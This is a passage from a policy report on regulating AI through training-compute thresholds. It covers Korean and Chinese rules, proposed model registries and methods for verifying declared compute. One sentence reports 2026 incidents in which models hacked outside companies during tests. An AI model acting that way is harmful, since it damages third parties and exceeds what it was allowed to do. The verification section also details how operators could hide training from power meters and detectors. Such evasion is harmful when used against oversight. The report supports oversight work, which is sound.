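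### South Korea's threshold

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Article 32 applies to AI systems whose cumulative training compute reaches a threshold that the government has set by decree at 10^26 FLOP. The operator must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and must have a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. It must submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

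South Korea's government also considers how advanced the technology is and how serious a risk the system poses, so compute is not sufficient on its own. If an inefficient model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train and performed no better than models two years older, its provider could argue in South Korea that the duties never applied, whereas in the EU it would have to rebut a presumption. The Korean approach spares providers of mediocre models unnecessary work, but it gives up much of the certainty that makes a compute threshold attractive.

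Companies must submit their results, so the ministry has a file on each covered system. But it gets no early warning, because Article 32 does not require a company to announce a run before starting it. A foreign company without a Korean office must appoint a representative in the country if it has worldwide revenue of at least 1 trillion won (very roughly $700 million), Korean AI revenue of at least 10 billion won, or an average of at least a million Korean users a day.

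South Korea's fines are trivial for a company that can afford a training run of 10^26 FLOP. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and a company that neglects its safety duties would normally face it only after ignoring an order to correct the problem. The government has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The prospect of a public dispute with the ministry is probably a stronger reason to comply.

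### China's register of algorithms and AI services

China has required companies to file algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, its internet regulator, since March 2022. The first rules covered recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose videos or news for each user. Rules on synthetic media followed in January 2023, and the Interim Measures for generative AI services in August 2023. A provider must file if its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities". Regulators read this phrase broadly, so it probably covers any chatbot open to the general public.

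Article 24 of the 2022 rules requires a filing to include the provider's name, the form of the service, the field in which it operates, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the information the provider intends to make public. The provider must file within ten working days of launching the service and report any change within ten working days. If the filing is complete, the regulator has 30 working days to register it and issue a number, which the provider must display on its website or app. The regulator publishes the registered algorithms with a short description of what each one does, but keeps the self-assessment confidential.

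Generative AI services go through a second, more demanding procedure. The provider must carry out a security assessment, and officials usually test the model themselves before adding it to the list. Under a 2024 technical standard, the provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, covering risks from political content to discrimination and breaches of privacy. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is tested on. A company effectively has to pass this procedure before it can offer a chatbot to the public, so it is much closer to licensing than to registration, although its Chinese name means "filing for the record".

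By the end of 2024, the regulator had listed 302 generative AI services, 238 of them added that year. Local offices had registered another 105 products through a simpler procedure for those built on models already listed. An authority can evidently maintain a growing public register of several hundred entries and check each one before listing it, which is relevant to the EU's AI Office as its workload grows. The Chinese tests, though, focus on what a service tells its users, so they provide much less evidence about whether a regulator could judge a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks or help design a weapon.

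The Interim Measures do not apply to companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory that trained a model with 10^27 FLOP and used it only for its own research would not have to file under them, but a start-up with a public chatbot would, even if its model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. By the 6PD formula, training the start-up's model would take 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the American threshold.

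## What would a registry record, and how would it connect to developers' systems?

No government has announced a register of training runs and their compute: China's register lists services, and New York's lists companies. Two proposals, however, describe a register of large models. Developers already hold most of the data such a register would need, in the software that assigns their chips and tracks their experiments. The harder task is to link those records to one model and keep its compute total correct as the model changes.

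### The Carnegie proposal of 2023

Hadfield and colleagues propose that developers describe their large models to the government in confidence, without handing over the models or the data files. The proposal sets no filing date, but a developer would in practice have to file before release, because deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal.

The Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could run the registry at first. Hadfield and colleagues thought existing laws on export controls and sensitive information might allow it to start without a new statute.

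A developer that filed inadequate or deceptive information would face substantial penalties, at minimum de-registration. The proposal specifies no fine, but de-registration could easily be worse than one, because customers could no longer lawfully use the model and the developer would lose its income from it.

Hadfield and colleagues expected most of the companies that registered to be harmless. They thought a registry would be useful partly because a company that evades such an easy requirement may deserve a closer look. But the authorities can only identify such a company if they have some other way to find its unregistered model.

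### The 2024 design

*AI Model Registries* developed the idea into a detailed specification. In its example, a developer would register a model that met any of these conditions:

- it took at least 10^26 operations to train;
- it trained on at least 10^14 tokens;
- it uses at least 10^12 active parameters;
- it took at least 10^23 operations and either trained mainly on data from a high-risk field or has demonstrably made dangerous work in one easier. The fields are nuclear, chemical and biological technology, cyberattacks, and self-replication or self-improvement.

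The token and parameter conditions add few models. By the 6PD formula, a model with 10^12 active parameters reaches 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens, so the parameter condition matters only for very large models trained on fewer tokens. The fourth condition adds far more, because many general-purpose models above 10^23 operations can now help with hacking, and a strict regulator could require their developers to register all of them.

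Developers would register a model before deploying it publicly. *AI Model Registries* considers an earlier deadline but rejects it for now, because early information is less reliable and companies train many models they never release. The paper acknowledges that a model can do harm before deployment, and it favors eventually giving governments visibility into development. The incidents of 2026, in which models hacked outside companies during tests, have strengthened the case for giving governments that visibility sooner.

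Developers would confirm or update their entries twice a year. Approved officials could read them, while the public could only look up whether a developer had registered a particular model. A developer that failed to register would pay a percentage of its annual turnover or a fixed daily fine. But the main pressure to register would come from business customers, who would have to check that any qualifying model they used was registered, or pay a fine themselves. This duty could start 6 to 12 months after the registry opened.

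However, a customer that finds no entry can't tell whether the developer broke the law or the model fell below every threshold, because the compute figures are secret. *AI Model Registries* expects developers to solve this by guaranteeing in their contracts that a model is registered or doesn't need to be. Large customers could insist on such a guarantee, but a small business would mostly have to trust the developer.

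### How the EU's documentation form compares

The EU's Code of Practice includes a Model Documentation Form with many of the same fields. The provider completes and keeps the form. The AI Office can request only the items it strictly needs, and it must state its legal basis and purpose. National authorities have to make their requests through the Office. Businesses that build on the model receive the part of the form meant for them without having to ask.

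| Field | Hadfield and colleagues | *AI Model Registries* | *Model Documentation Form* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Possible measure of size | Total including post-training, accurate to 10% | Two significant figures for the AI Office, order of magnitude for national authorities |
| Parameters | Possible measure of size | Total and active | Total for the AI Office, a range for others |
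| Training data | Description | Number of tokens, accurate to 5%, and types of data | Amount, types, origin, selection and filtering |
| Design and training | Training methods | General architecture, number and types of layers | General architecture, training steps, reasons for main choices |
| Hardware | Not mentioned | Total speed of the clusters, name of any cloud provider | Length of training, chip-days for each type of chip, energy used |
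| Test results | Known capabilities | Methods and results of the developer's own tests | No field |
| Security | Not mentioned | Protection of weights, data and code | No field |
| Relation to other models | Not mentioned | Model family and version | Names of any models it modifies |

The missing test results and security measures belong in the Code's Model Report. Signatories send it to the AI Office by the time they put a model with systemic risk on the market and within five days of a confirmed update, according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025). They must also update it at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions. That matches the twice-yearly updates in *AI Model Registries*.

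Some of the form's figures are less exact than they look. Providers give compute to two significant figures, although the European guidelines tolerate an error of 30%. They may round chip-days to one significant figure, so "2 × 10^5 H100 days" could mean anything from 150,000 to 250,000. An official could use that figure to catch a large error in the declared compute, but not a small one.

### The life of one entry

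The developer in an earlier example used 7 × 10^25 FLOP on pre-training, 1 × 10^25 on private synthetic data and 2.5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. Suppose a new law, unlike any current law, both counted all of this toward a threshold of 10^26 and required a registry entry from the planning stage onward.

The company opens the entry when it reserves chips for the run. It takes the data from its capacity plan (the internal budget that divides chips among teams) and from the planned numbers of parameters and tokens. Everything in the entry is still a forecast, including the total of 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP. The closest equivalent in force is the EU's advance notification.

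When training starts, the cluster's scheduler, the program that assigns chips to jobs, logs the time, the number of chips and who launched the job. The company's experiment tracker, where researchers store each run's settings, datasets and results, records the actual number of parameters and the tokens processed so far. During pre-training, which takes about 20 days on the cluster of 100,000 H100s, the company can calculate compute from the tracker's token count and compare it with the scheduler's chip-hours.

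Suppose a model is still below the threshold of 10^26 FLOP when pre-training ends. One team then generates synthetic data, another begins reinforcement learning, and the total passes the threshold once reinforcement learning has used 2 × 10^25 FLOP. To determine when the crossing happened, the company needs a lineage record, which shows which saved copy of the model each job started from and which copy it produced. Developers often keep this record in an internal catalogue that they also call a model registry. Any later fine-tuning adds another job to the lineage and more FLOP to the total.

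At deployment, the developer's evaluation reports supply the test results, and its release records supply the date, the version and how customers can access the model. *AI Model Registries* proposes that the developer first register the model at this point, with the compute used earlier already included in the total.

When the company retires the model, the company's release records show the date it was withdrawn, and its inference logs show whether anyone still uses the model. *AI Model Registries* includes a field for models that are no longer on the market. Neither proposal specifies when to delete an entry. The entry is worth keeping because the company still has the weights, other developers may have built on the model, and anyone can keep running a copy if the weights were published.

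### A stable identifier for a changing model

Developers often present a large group of models as one model. According to *AI Model Registries*, GPT-3 was eight models when OpenAI published it and has since grown to at least fifty. The EU counts all of a provider's later changes to a model as part of the same model. This keeps the compute total simple, but a single registry entry could then cover versions with very different abilities.

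*AI Model Registries* proposes grouping versions of a model into families. The developer would submit full details only when a new version exceeded the family's most capable one by about 20% in size, compute or training data, or on a test of a dangerous capability. For smaller changes, it would report only the new version's name. If the developer compared each version with the one just before it, five successive increases of 15% would double the compute without triggering a full submission. Comparing each version with the last full submission would prevent this, and the twice-yearly updates would limit how outdated the registry could become.

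The proposal's time limits are also inconsistent. It suggests requiring a full submission after three years, but a version released more than two years after the first registration must already be registered under a new family, which requires a full submission.

A developer would have an incentive to group all its models into one large family. To discourage this, *AI Model Registries* proposes applying the strictest duties triggered by any member to the whole family. If one version needed stronger security because of its abilities, every version would need it.

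Some important changes to a model use very little compute. Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog, mentions institutions that quickly changed what openly available models could do by fine-tuning them on fairly small datasets. Only the test of dangerous capabilities could detect such a change, and *AI Model Registries* acknowledged in 2024 that no reliable test of this kind existed yet.

A workable registry would probably give each large pre-training run a permanent number, and each later version its own number with a link to its parent. It could also store a hash of each version, a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if even one parameter does. The EU form already accepts a hash as evidence of a model's authenticity. For models that customers reach online, it accepts a web address instead, but a company can replace the model without changing the address.

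Test results also need to identify the model version tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes a "claim registry", in which every safety claim in a developer's report on a model would have an identifier and a link to its evidence. If a company gave the model more reinforcement learning, an official could see which claims were based on tests of the earlier version, and the company could revise those without rewriting the whole report.

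### Adding up compute across teams and cloud providers

The developer in the example may run pre-training on its own cluster, generate synthetic data on one company's cloud and do reinforcement learning on another's. Each cloud company can bill for the chips it supplied, but the bill need not show which model the chips were used to train. The table converts the example into chip-hours, using invented but plausible utilisation rates. Generating text usually uses less of a chip's arithmetic speed than pre-training does.

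| Work | Location | H100-hours | Utilisation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Own cluster | 49 million | 40% | 7 × 10^25 |
| Synthetic data | First cloud | 14 million | 20% | 1 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning | Second cloud | 28 million | 25% | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Total | | 91 million | | 1.05 × 10^26 |

If the company applied the 40% rate to all 91 million hours, it would calculate 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 24% too high. If it forgot the second cloud, it would calculate 8 × 10^25 and wrongly conclude that it was below the threshold.

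Ordinary scheduler logs may not contain enough for this calculation. The University of Chicago's *Utilization*, a public page about a computing cluster, reports the chip-hours that the scheduler allocated, but the scheduler doesn't record whether the chips were busy or which type they were. An H100 is about three times as fast as an A100, so the same log entry could represent very different amounts of compute. The page's utilisation figure of 77.7% is the share of available hours assigned to jobs. Using it as the utilisation rate in the hardware formula would give almost twice the compute that a rate of 40% gives. Frontier developers very likely monitor their chips more closely, but a registry could not assume that every company does.

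*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) contains the most detailed public design for a suitable log. Its purpose is to let outsiders verify that AI companies have shifted computing away from making models more capable, rather than to register training runs. Each company would keep a database of everything that runs on its chips. Every entry would give the chip-hours, chip type, time and user. Entries for research jobs would also include the code, the datasets and links to any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. Entries for inference would also include the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training.

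The company would then convert all its chip-hours into a common unit, such as hours on an H100, and sort the work by purpose with the help of AI and human reviewers. About every two weeks, it would publish the share of compute used for each purpose, and an outside auditor would verify the figures. In one illustration, research that makes models more capable uses 64% of compute and serving customers uses 19%.

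A registry could reuse many of these entries. The record of which output feeds into training would help a company find the compute used to generate its synthetic data, and the links between jobs would help it trace the many small jobs in reinforcement learning. But Dean and Larsen's table has no field for the model in research jobs. The company would have to add one to tell from the log alone which model a training job had contributed to.

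The company would also need to total the compute used for each model over the model's whole life. Dean and Larsen's totals instead cover all capability research over a short period, including experiments that the EU does not count. Their sample log includes a research job of 96,000 chip-hours. On H100s at 40% utilisation, that would be about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, so a model could reach 10^26 through some 700 such jobs. A company that relied on staff to notice large jobs could easily miss jobs of this size.

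### An alert before the threshold

A developer might set its software to send a warning when a model's training compute reaches 90% of the 10^26 FLOP threshold. The example cluster performs about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP a day, so the warning would come less than three days before the model crossed the threshold. Two weeks' notice would require a warning at about 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly half the threshold, and that warning would often be a false alarm.

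The company can get an earlier warning by working from its plans. Whenever a team requests chips, the software would add the compute requested to the compute the model has already used and the compute for jobs that managers have approved. In the example, it would flag the request for reinforcement learning before the job began, because the total would rise from 8 × 10^25 to 1.05 × 10^26. If the company thought its figures might be 10% too low, it could set the alert at 9.1 × 10^25 instead.

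A company could also program its scheduler to hold a flagged job until a compliance officer confirmed the filing was complete. Schedulers already enforce limits on how many chips each team may use, so this would be a small addition.

### Filing by form or by automated interface

Existing official channels, including the EU's filing platform and New York's portal, accept forms and documents. None of the authorities discussed here has announced a connection that takes compute figures directly from a developer's scheduler or experiment tracker, and people still transfer the information from these internal tools to the filing channels.

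An automated interface would let the developer's software send structured data to the registry, for example after each training job. Officials would get current figures in a standard format, with fewer copying errors. But they would receive many provisional figures, and it would be less clear who was responsible for a wrong one. The connection could also give hackers another route into the developer's systems or the government's.

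Submitting entries to a registry of large models doesn't need much automation, because an entry might change a few times a year and a person can submit it in minutes once the figures are ready. Adding up the compute used by hundreds of jobs is slow and error-prone, so it would make more sense for the developer to automate that calculation and have its software prepare a file in a standard format. A named manager would then check, sign and upload the file. Developers and regulators have not yet agreed on such a format.

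### Trade secrets and the risk of theft

Companies could reasonably object that a registry would expose their methods. The 2024 proposal tries to collect only what the government needs, leaving out the sources of training data, the locations of data centres and any design detail that would let a competitor copy the model. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues argue that disclosing the industry's general technical measures would not change who is ahead, because most frontier companies in the United States and China probably already understand them. They make an exception for recent breakthroughs.

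That reply is persuasive for the compute and token counts of a finished model, which outsiders already try to estimate, but less so for planned runs. A competitor that learned the size and date of a company's next run could guess when the model would come out and how good it might be. A registry of training runs would therefore need stricter secrecy than a registry of released models.

Governments do not always keep sensitive information and sites secure. *AI Model Registries* cites the 2015 theft of 22.1 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management and a break-in by three pacifists at a site holding 100 tons of enriched uranium. A central registry would also put in one place information that a thief would otherwise have to steal from several companies.

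The model weights would stay with the developers under both proposals, so a thief who copied the registry could not run the models. The test results are a greater danger. *AI Model Registries* suggests that developers report successful attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and these reports could show an attacker where to begin. Compute figures are much less useful to an attacker, so a registry could store them in the main entry. For each evaluation report, that entry could record only the date and title, and officials would read the full report on a separate, more secure system.

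### The cost of filing

Filling in the forms costs very little compared with training. The written answers in the EU's form have a combined recommended length of about 3,000 words. The US government estimated that its abandoned scheme would have taken a company roughly 330 hours a year. *AI Model Registries* argues that the American scheme's quarterly reports would have kept developers under constant administrative pressure without producing much extra safety information, and that two updates a year would be better.

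Setting up the records would cost more, especially for a company that has never linked its training jobs to particular models. Companies that operate in several countries may also have to describe the same model in several formats. *AI Model Registries* suggests that governments align their forms, or accept a registration from another country in place of their own.

These requirements are not a serious burden for a company that spends $100 million on a single run, but they could be for a university laboratory that trains a biological model with 10^23 operations and has no compliance staff. A registry with a threshold that low would need a much shorter form.

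### Whether registration leads to licensing

Critics can also object that once a government knows about every large model, it will start to decide which ones to allow. Supporters of registration have given these critics some evidence. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a path on which companies first notify the government of planned runs, later submit a risk assessment, and may eventually need approval. Hadfield and colleagues call registration "an important foundational step" if society wants a licensing system.

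*AI Model Registries* says its proposal is not meant as a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation. It would exclude licences and compulsory standards from the registry because nobody yet knows how to test frontier models well enough to enforce such rules. But it lists licences and compulsory off-switches among the measures a registry could later support.

A supporter can reply that legislators would normally have to pass another law to create a licence, and that they could do so even if no registry existed. The EU has required notifications since August 2025 and has not moved on to licences. China is the counterexample, because its filing procedure for chatbots works much like a licence.

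Under the Carnegie proposal, officials could de-register a model if they found the developer's disclosures inadequate, and using the model would then be illegal. An official who kept asking for more detail would have nearly the same power as one who could refuse a licence. Legislators could limit this power by listing the required fields in the statute, requiring the agency to accept any complete filing within a fixed number of days, and allowing only a court to cancel an entry.

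## How can a regulator check what developers declare?

A regulator needs to check that developers have declared the right amount of compute and that nobody has done a large training run without declaring it. Erben and colleagues treat these as separate tasks in their study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Checking a declared amount is mostly accounting, and the regulator can start with documents. Ruling out undeclared runs is harder because the regulator first has to find everyone who has enough chips for one.

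Among the laws described above, only the EU's clearly requires developers to give the authority a compute figure that it could check.

### Checking a declared amount

An auditor can calculate a run's total compute from the model's design and token count, and again from the chips and the hours they ran. Erben and colleagues report that the two results usually agree to within a factor of two, even when some inputs are guesses. They would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. That is a loose test, since the European and Californian thresholds are only tenfold apart. A regulator should ask developers to explain much smaller gaps.

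Suppose a company declares 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, just below 10^26, and according to its records used 100 million hours on H100s. The chips could have performed 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP in that time at their full 16-bit speed. Language-model training typically reaches between 20% and 60% of full speed, so the total should be between about 7 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^26. The declared figure implies 27%, which is low but possible. If the company had declared 1 × 10^25, the implied utilisation would be under 3%, and an auditor could reject the figure immediately.

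The company also reports 500 billion active parameters and 32 trillion tokens, which give 9.6 × 10^25 by the 6PD formula. If those numbers are true, the formula's error is small. For Llama 3.1 405B, it differs from a detailed calculation by about 6%. But a company that actually used 47 trillion tokens, for a total of 1.4 × 10^26, could also report 32 trillion, and its chip-hours would still be consistent with that claim.

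The auditor can narrow the range by asking how many tokens per second the cluster processed, or by running a short stretch of the same code on similar chips. If the company's real utilisation was between 38% and 42%, the total would have to be between 1.35 and 1.5 × 10^26, and the false token count would be obvious. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every 30 minutes, so Erben and colleagues suggest accepting averages for the whole run instead of requiring a log from every chip.

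But all these figures come from the company, and a company determined to lie can make them agree. Invoices from a cloud provider are better evidence because another business produced them. The provider knows how many chips the customer rented, for how long, and how fast the links between them were. This gives an upper limit on the compute used for the training run, since the customer may have used some of the hours for something else. Invoices help much less when the developer owns its data centres or is itself a cloud company, as Google is. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest that European regulators could encourage developers to voluntarily request the data from their cloud providers as proof of compliance.

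### How much an electricity bill reveals

Developers of general-purpose models in the EU must document their known or estimated energy use, and an auditor can check the declared chip-hours against it. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100 million hours at full power would take 70 gigawatt-hours for the chips alone. A developer that used this much electricity but declared only 50 million hours would have to explain the difference.

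Energy is a much poorer guide to the number of operations. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much extra work an operator could hide from a perfect power meter on Nvidia A100s. The energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the values multiplied and the chip's voltage. An operator can therefore run its declared work on less energy and use the energy saved for hidden work. One such schedule hid computation equal to 41% of what the machine could have done at full speed in the declared format. The theoretical upper limit was 116%, which exceeds 100% because the hidden work can use a faster format.

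The example cluster of 100,000 H100s could perform 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 30 days at full speed. If H100s behaved like the A100s, an operator could hide up to 41% of that, or about 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP, which is enough for an entire run above the American threshold. The upper limit fell to 5.9% when the auditor could re-run the declared work under the same conditions and the operator faced the tightest restrictions, but that would still be 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP a month.

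### Replaying parts of a training run

Developers regularly save copies of a model during training. An auditor with the saved copies and the training data can repeat the training from one copy to the next and check whether the result nearly matches the later copy. The match is never exact, because small hardware differences accumulate. Repeating a few randomly chosen stretches takes far less compute than repeating the whole run, and the developer can't predict which stretches the auditor will choose.

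Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, combine occasional replays with quick "fingerprints" of how the model behaves during training. They report that the method added little work for the developer in tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 405B is about 200 times larger than the biggest of these, so the method still needs to be tested at the scale that thresholds cover.

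### Finding runs that nobody declared

Few organisations have enough chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP, so a regulator could start by listing those that do. Some companies announce their purchases. Meta, for example, said it was acquiring 350,000 H100s, which at 40% utilisation could perform 10^26 FLOP in a little over eight days. Satellite images and electricity use can reveal other large sites. A compulsory register of clusters, similar to the reporting required by the 2023 executive order, would give a more complete list, especially if chip sellers also had to report large sales.

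Know-your-customer rules would extend the list to companies that rent computing power. Cloud providers would have to identify large customers and their real owners, as banks already do to prevent money laundering. Without these rules, a developer could split a training run among several clouds through companies with different names, and each provider would see only an ordinary customer. Even with them, the regulator would have to combine the providers' reports to notice that the customers had the same owner.

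*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) assesses checks that the United States could introduce within about a year. It rates customer identity checks as established and moderately effective, but these only screen buyers before a sale. Audits of the computing capacity that cloud companies supply would be new. Inspectors could also visit data centres and compare serial numbers with official records, but they can be deceived even on site. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors allege that the scheme used fake servers with genuine-looking serial-number stickers to deceive inspectors, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

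A company can also try to prove that it did not carry out a large run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes "compute accounting", in which the company shows what all its jobs were and that together they used the full capacity of its data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that the company only needs to account for a large enough share of that capacity.

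The example cluster has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. A hidden run of 10^26 FLOP would need 70 million of them at 40% utilisation, so the company would have to account for at least 68% of its hours to rule one out. If the hidden run could reach 60% utilisation, the required share would rise to 78%. Unexplained hours could also accumulate over several quarters, so the regulator would have to track them over a period longer than any plausible run.

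Employees may be the best source of information. A large run involves many people, any of whom could report it through the AI Office's whistleblower channel, with protection from retaliation under EU law. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes whistleblower programmes as ready to use, but says their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

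### Shavit's proposal for checking chips

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a system covering both declared and undeclared runs. Software built into each AI chip would copy the model weights in the chip's memory at random moments and record a hash of them. Developers would keep a "training transcript" containing the data, the settings and saved copies of the model. Governments would maintain a directory of who owned each chip, starting at the factory.

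An inspector would choose chips at random from the directory, read their hashes and ask the owner for the transcript that produced each one. They would then replay parts of the training on a computer cluster they both trusted, so the inspector could confirm the transcript without taking away the company's data. If a company had hidden a run, some of its chips would hold hashes that didn't match any training it had declared.

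The number of inspections is surprisingly small for a large run. Suppose the limit is 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, and a company with 100,000 H100s takes a run to twice the limit, spreading the second half over a year. At full speed, the second half occupies about 4% of its chips. Each chip makes a copy every ten days on average, so a chip in the run has a 95% chance of holding at least one from the past 30 days. A random inspection therefore exposes the run with a probability of about 0.04 × 0.95 = 0.038, and the chance that n inspections all miss it is:

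(1 − 0.038)^n

About 60 inspections a year reduce this to 10%. The calculation covers only the second half of the run, because copies made before it passed the limit don't prove a violation.

Catching smaller runs takes far more inspections. Shavit estimated that catching a run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 people, slightly fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

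The harder problems are technical. Researchers had no proven way to detect a forged transcript, and the chip's software couldn't reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. A company might also declare one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one stopped. To prevent this, Shavit proposed requiring every run to start from random weights that an inspector could reproduce. Many of the hundreds of thousands of chips already sold lacked the necessary security features, and governments might not be able to find those chips.

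### Detecting training from power use

Later researchers have tested whether physical measurements can distinguish training from other work. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200, a successor to the H100. They used five-second recordings to distinguish training from inference and non-AI work, with 97% accuracy on models they had not used to develop the test.

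Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the chips' own readings of power, temperature and activity to detect hidden training. The method was 98.2% accurate overall but between 43% and 87% accurate on the hardest disguised workloads. Built-in readings require no extra equipment, but a regulator can trust them only if the operator can't falsify them.

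A regulator could record what the declared work looks like and flag anything different, without having to anticipate every disguise. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on a single H200 with a small model. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. But adding 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples of declared work in the original recordings made it miss one form of hidden training completely, without any false alarms to reveal the problem.

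Official meters would more realistically measure a whole building than a single chip. Large training runs alternate between calculation and communication about once a second, so their power use rises and falls. In simulations for *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used this rhythm to detect at least 96% of undisguised runs, with a 1% false alarm rate. The best disguise, which varied the amount of work in each cycle, escaped detection over a full day in at most 13% of runs. In small experiments, it required roughly two to four times as much compute to train an equally good model. Nobody has yet confirmed these results at a real data centre, and other work with a similar rhythm can also trigger the alarm.

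These tests show that training is happening but not how many FLOP it has used, so they can't distinguish a run above the threshold from the thousands of smaller runs that are legal. Reinforcement learning complicates detection further because generating a model's attempts at a task looks like inference but counts toward the EU's threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as the methods converge.

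### Which checks are available now

The European Commission can already demand the documents for a basic comparison. Most of the stronger checks require new powers, new equipment or both.

| Check | What it can establish | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing design, chip-hours and energy use | Whether a declared total is plausible | Nothing essential in the EU |
| Whistleblowers, public announcements, satellite images | Leads on undeclared runs and clusters | Nothing essential |
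| Compulsory reports from cloud providers | Who rented enough chips, and the most compute they could have used | New law and international cooperation |
| Registers of large clusters and chip sales | Who owns enough chips | New law |
| Replaying parts of a run | Whether training records are genuine | A cluster both sides trust, and tests on large models |
| Independent power meters | Whether training is taking place | Legal access, installation and tests in real data centres |
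| Logs of model weights on chips | Which run a chip worked on | Secure chips and software, and a directory of owners |

For now, a regulator has a good chance of catching a company that declares a tenth of its compute, but a poor chance of catching one that declares two-thirds. The EU's 30% tolerance makes small understatements even harder to prove.

### What outsiders can learn about closed models

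Outsiders have none of the regulator's powers, and developers rarely publish their training compute. As of October 2026, there appeared to be no public compute estimates for the closed models released that year. Their developers keep parameter and token counts secret, so outsiders can't use the 6PD formula to estimate compute.

Knowing the size of a developer's cluster helps only a little. If an outsider knows that a company has 100,000 H100s and assumes it used them all for one run, the total could still be between 1.0 × 10^26 and 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP, because large runs usually last two to four months and utilisation could be between 20% and 60%. If the company might have used only half the chips, the lower figure falls to 5 × 10^25, and the outsider can no longer tell whether the model passed the American threshold. The outsider also wouldn't know about compute rented elsewhere for synthetic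 data or reinforcement learning.

Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could also use test scores to spot-check models whose developers claim to be well below the threshold. Epoch AI's estimates of compute from test scores contain errors, so an outsider might reasonably treat a surprisingly high score as a reason to ask for the developer's records, but not as proof that the declared compute is false.

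## How well does training compute track risk?

The case for compute thresholds assumes that more training compute makes models more capable and that more capable models are more dangerous. Each relationship can hold on average and still fail for a particular model, and the errors accumulate. As a hypothetical example, suppose the correlation is 0.9 between compute and capability and 0.6 between capability and risk. If both relationships are linear and compute affects risk only through capability, the correlation between compute and risk is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Researchers have studied the relationship between compute and capability for years, but nobody has a measure of risk good enough to calculate its correlation with capability.

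### What scaling laws measure

Much of the evidence for the first link comes from scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from the size of its training run. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it did not train on, and it falls as the model gives the correct token a higher probability.

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the 2020 paper behind the 6PD formula, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They also varied the models' shape and the length of training. When they enlarged the model and the data together, loss fell smoothly as compute grew:

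L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times as much compute reduces loss by 11% (it multiplies loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89). The model's shape, such as its number of layers, made little difference.

In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and found that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of data they used. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. That took about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on a broad exam-style test and Gopher scored 60%, so dividing about the same compute differently between parameters and data had produced a clearly better model.

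Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for loss, with P parameters and D tokens:

L = 1.69 + 406 / P^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because no model can predict text perfectly. With compute divided optimally between parameters and data, the formula gives a loss of about 1.85 at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and 1.80 at the American threshold of 10^26. The typical probability that the model gives to the correct token rises from 15.8% to 16.5%. Researchers at Epoch AI later corrected the constants, which makes the improvement slightly smaller. A regulator can't tell from such a small change whether the larger model has learned to find vulnerabilities in software.

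### From lower loss to new abilities

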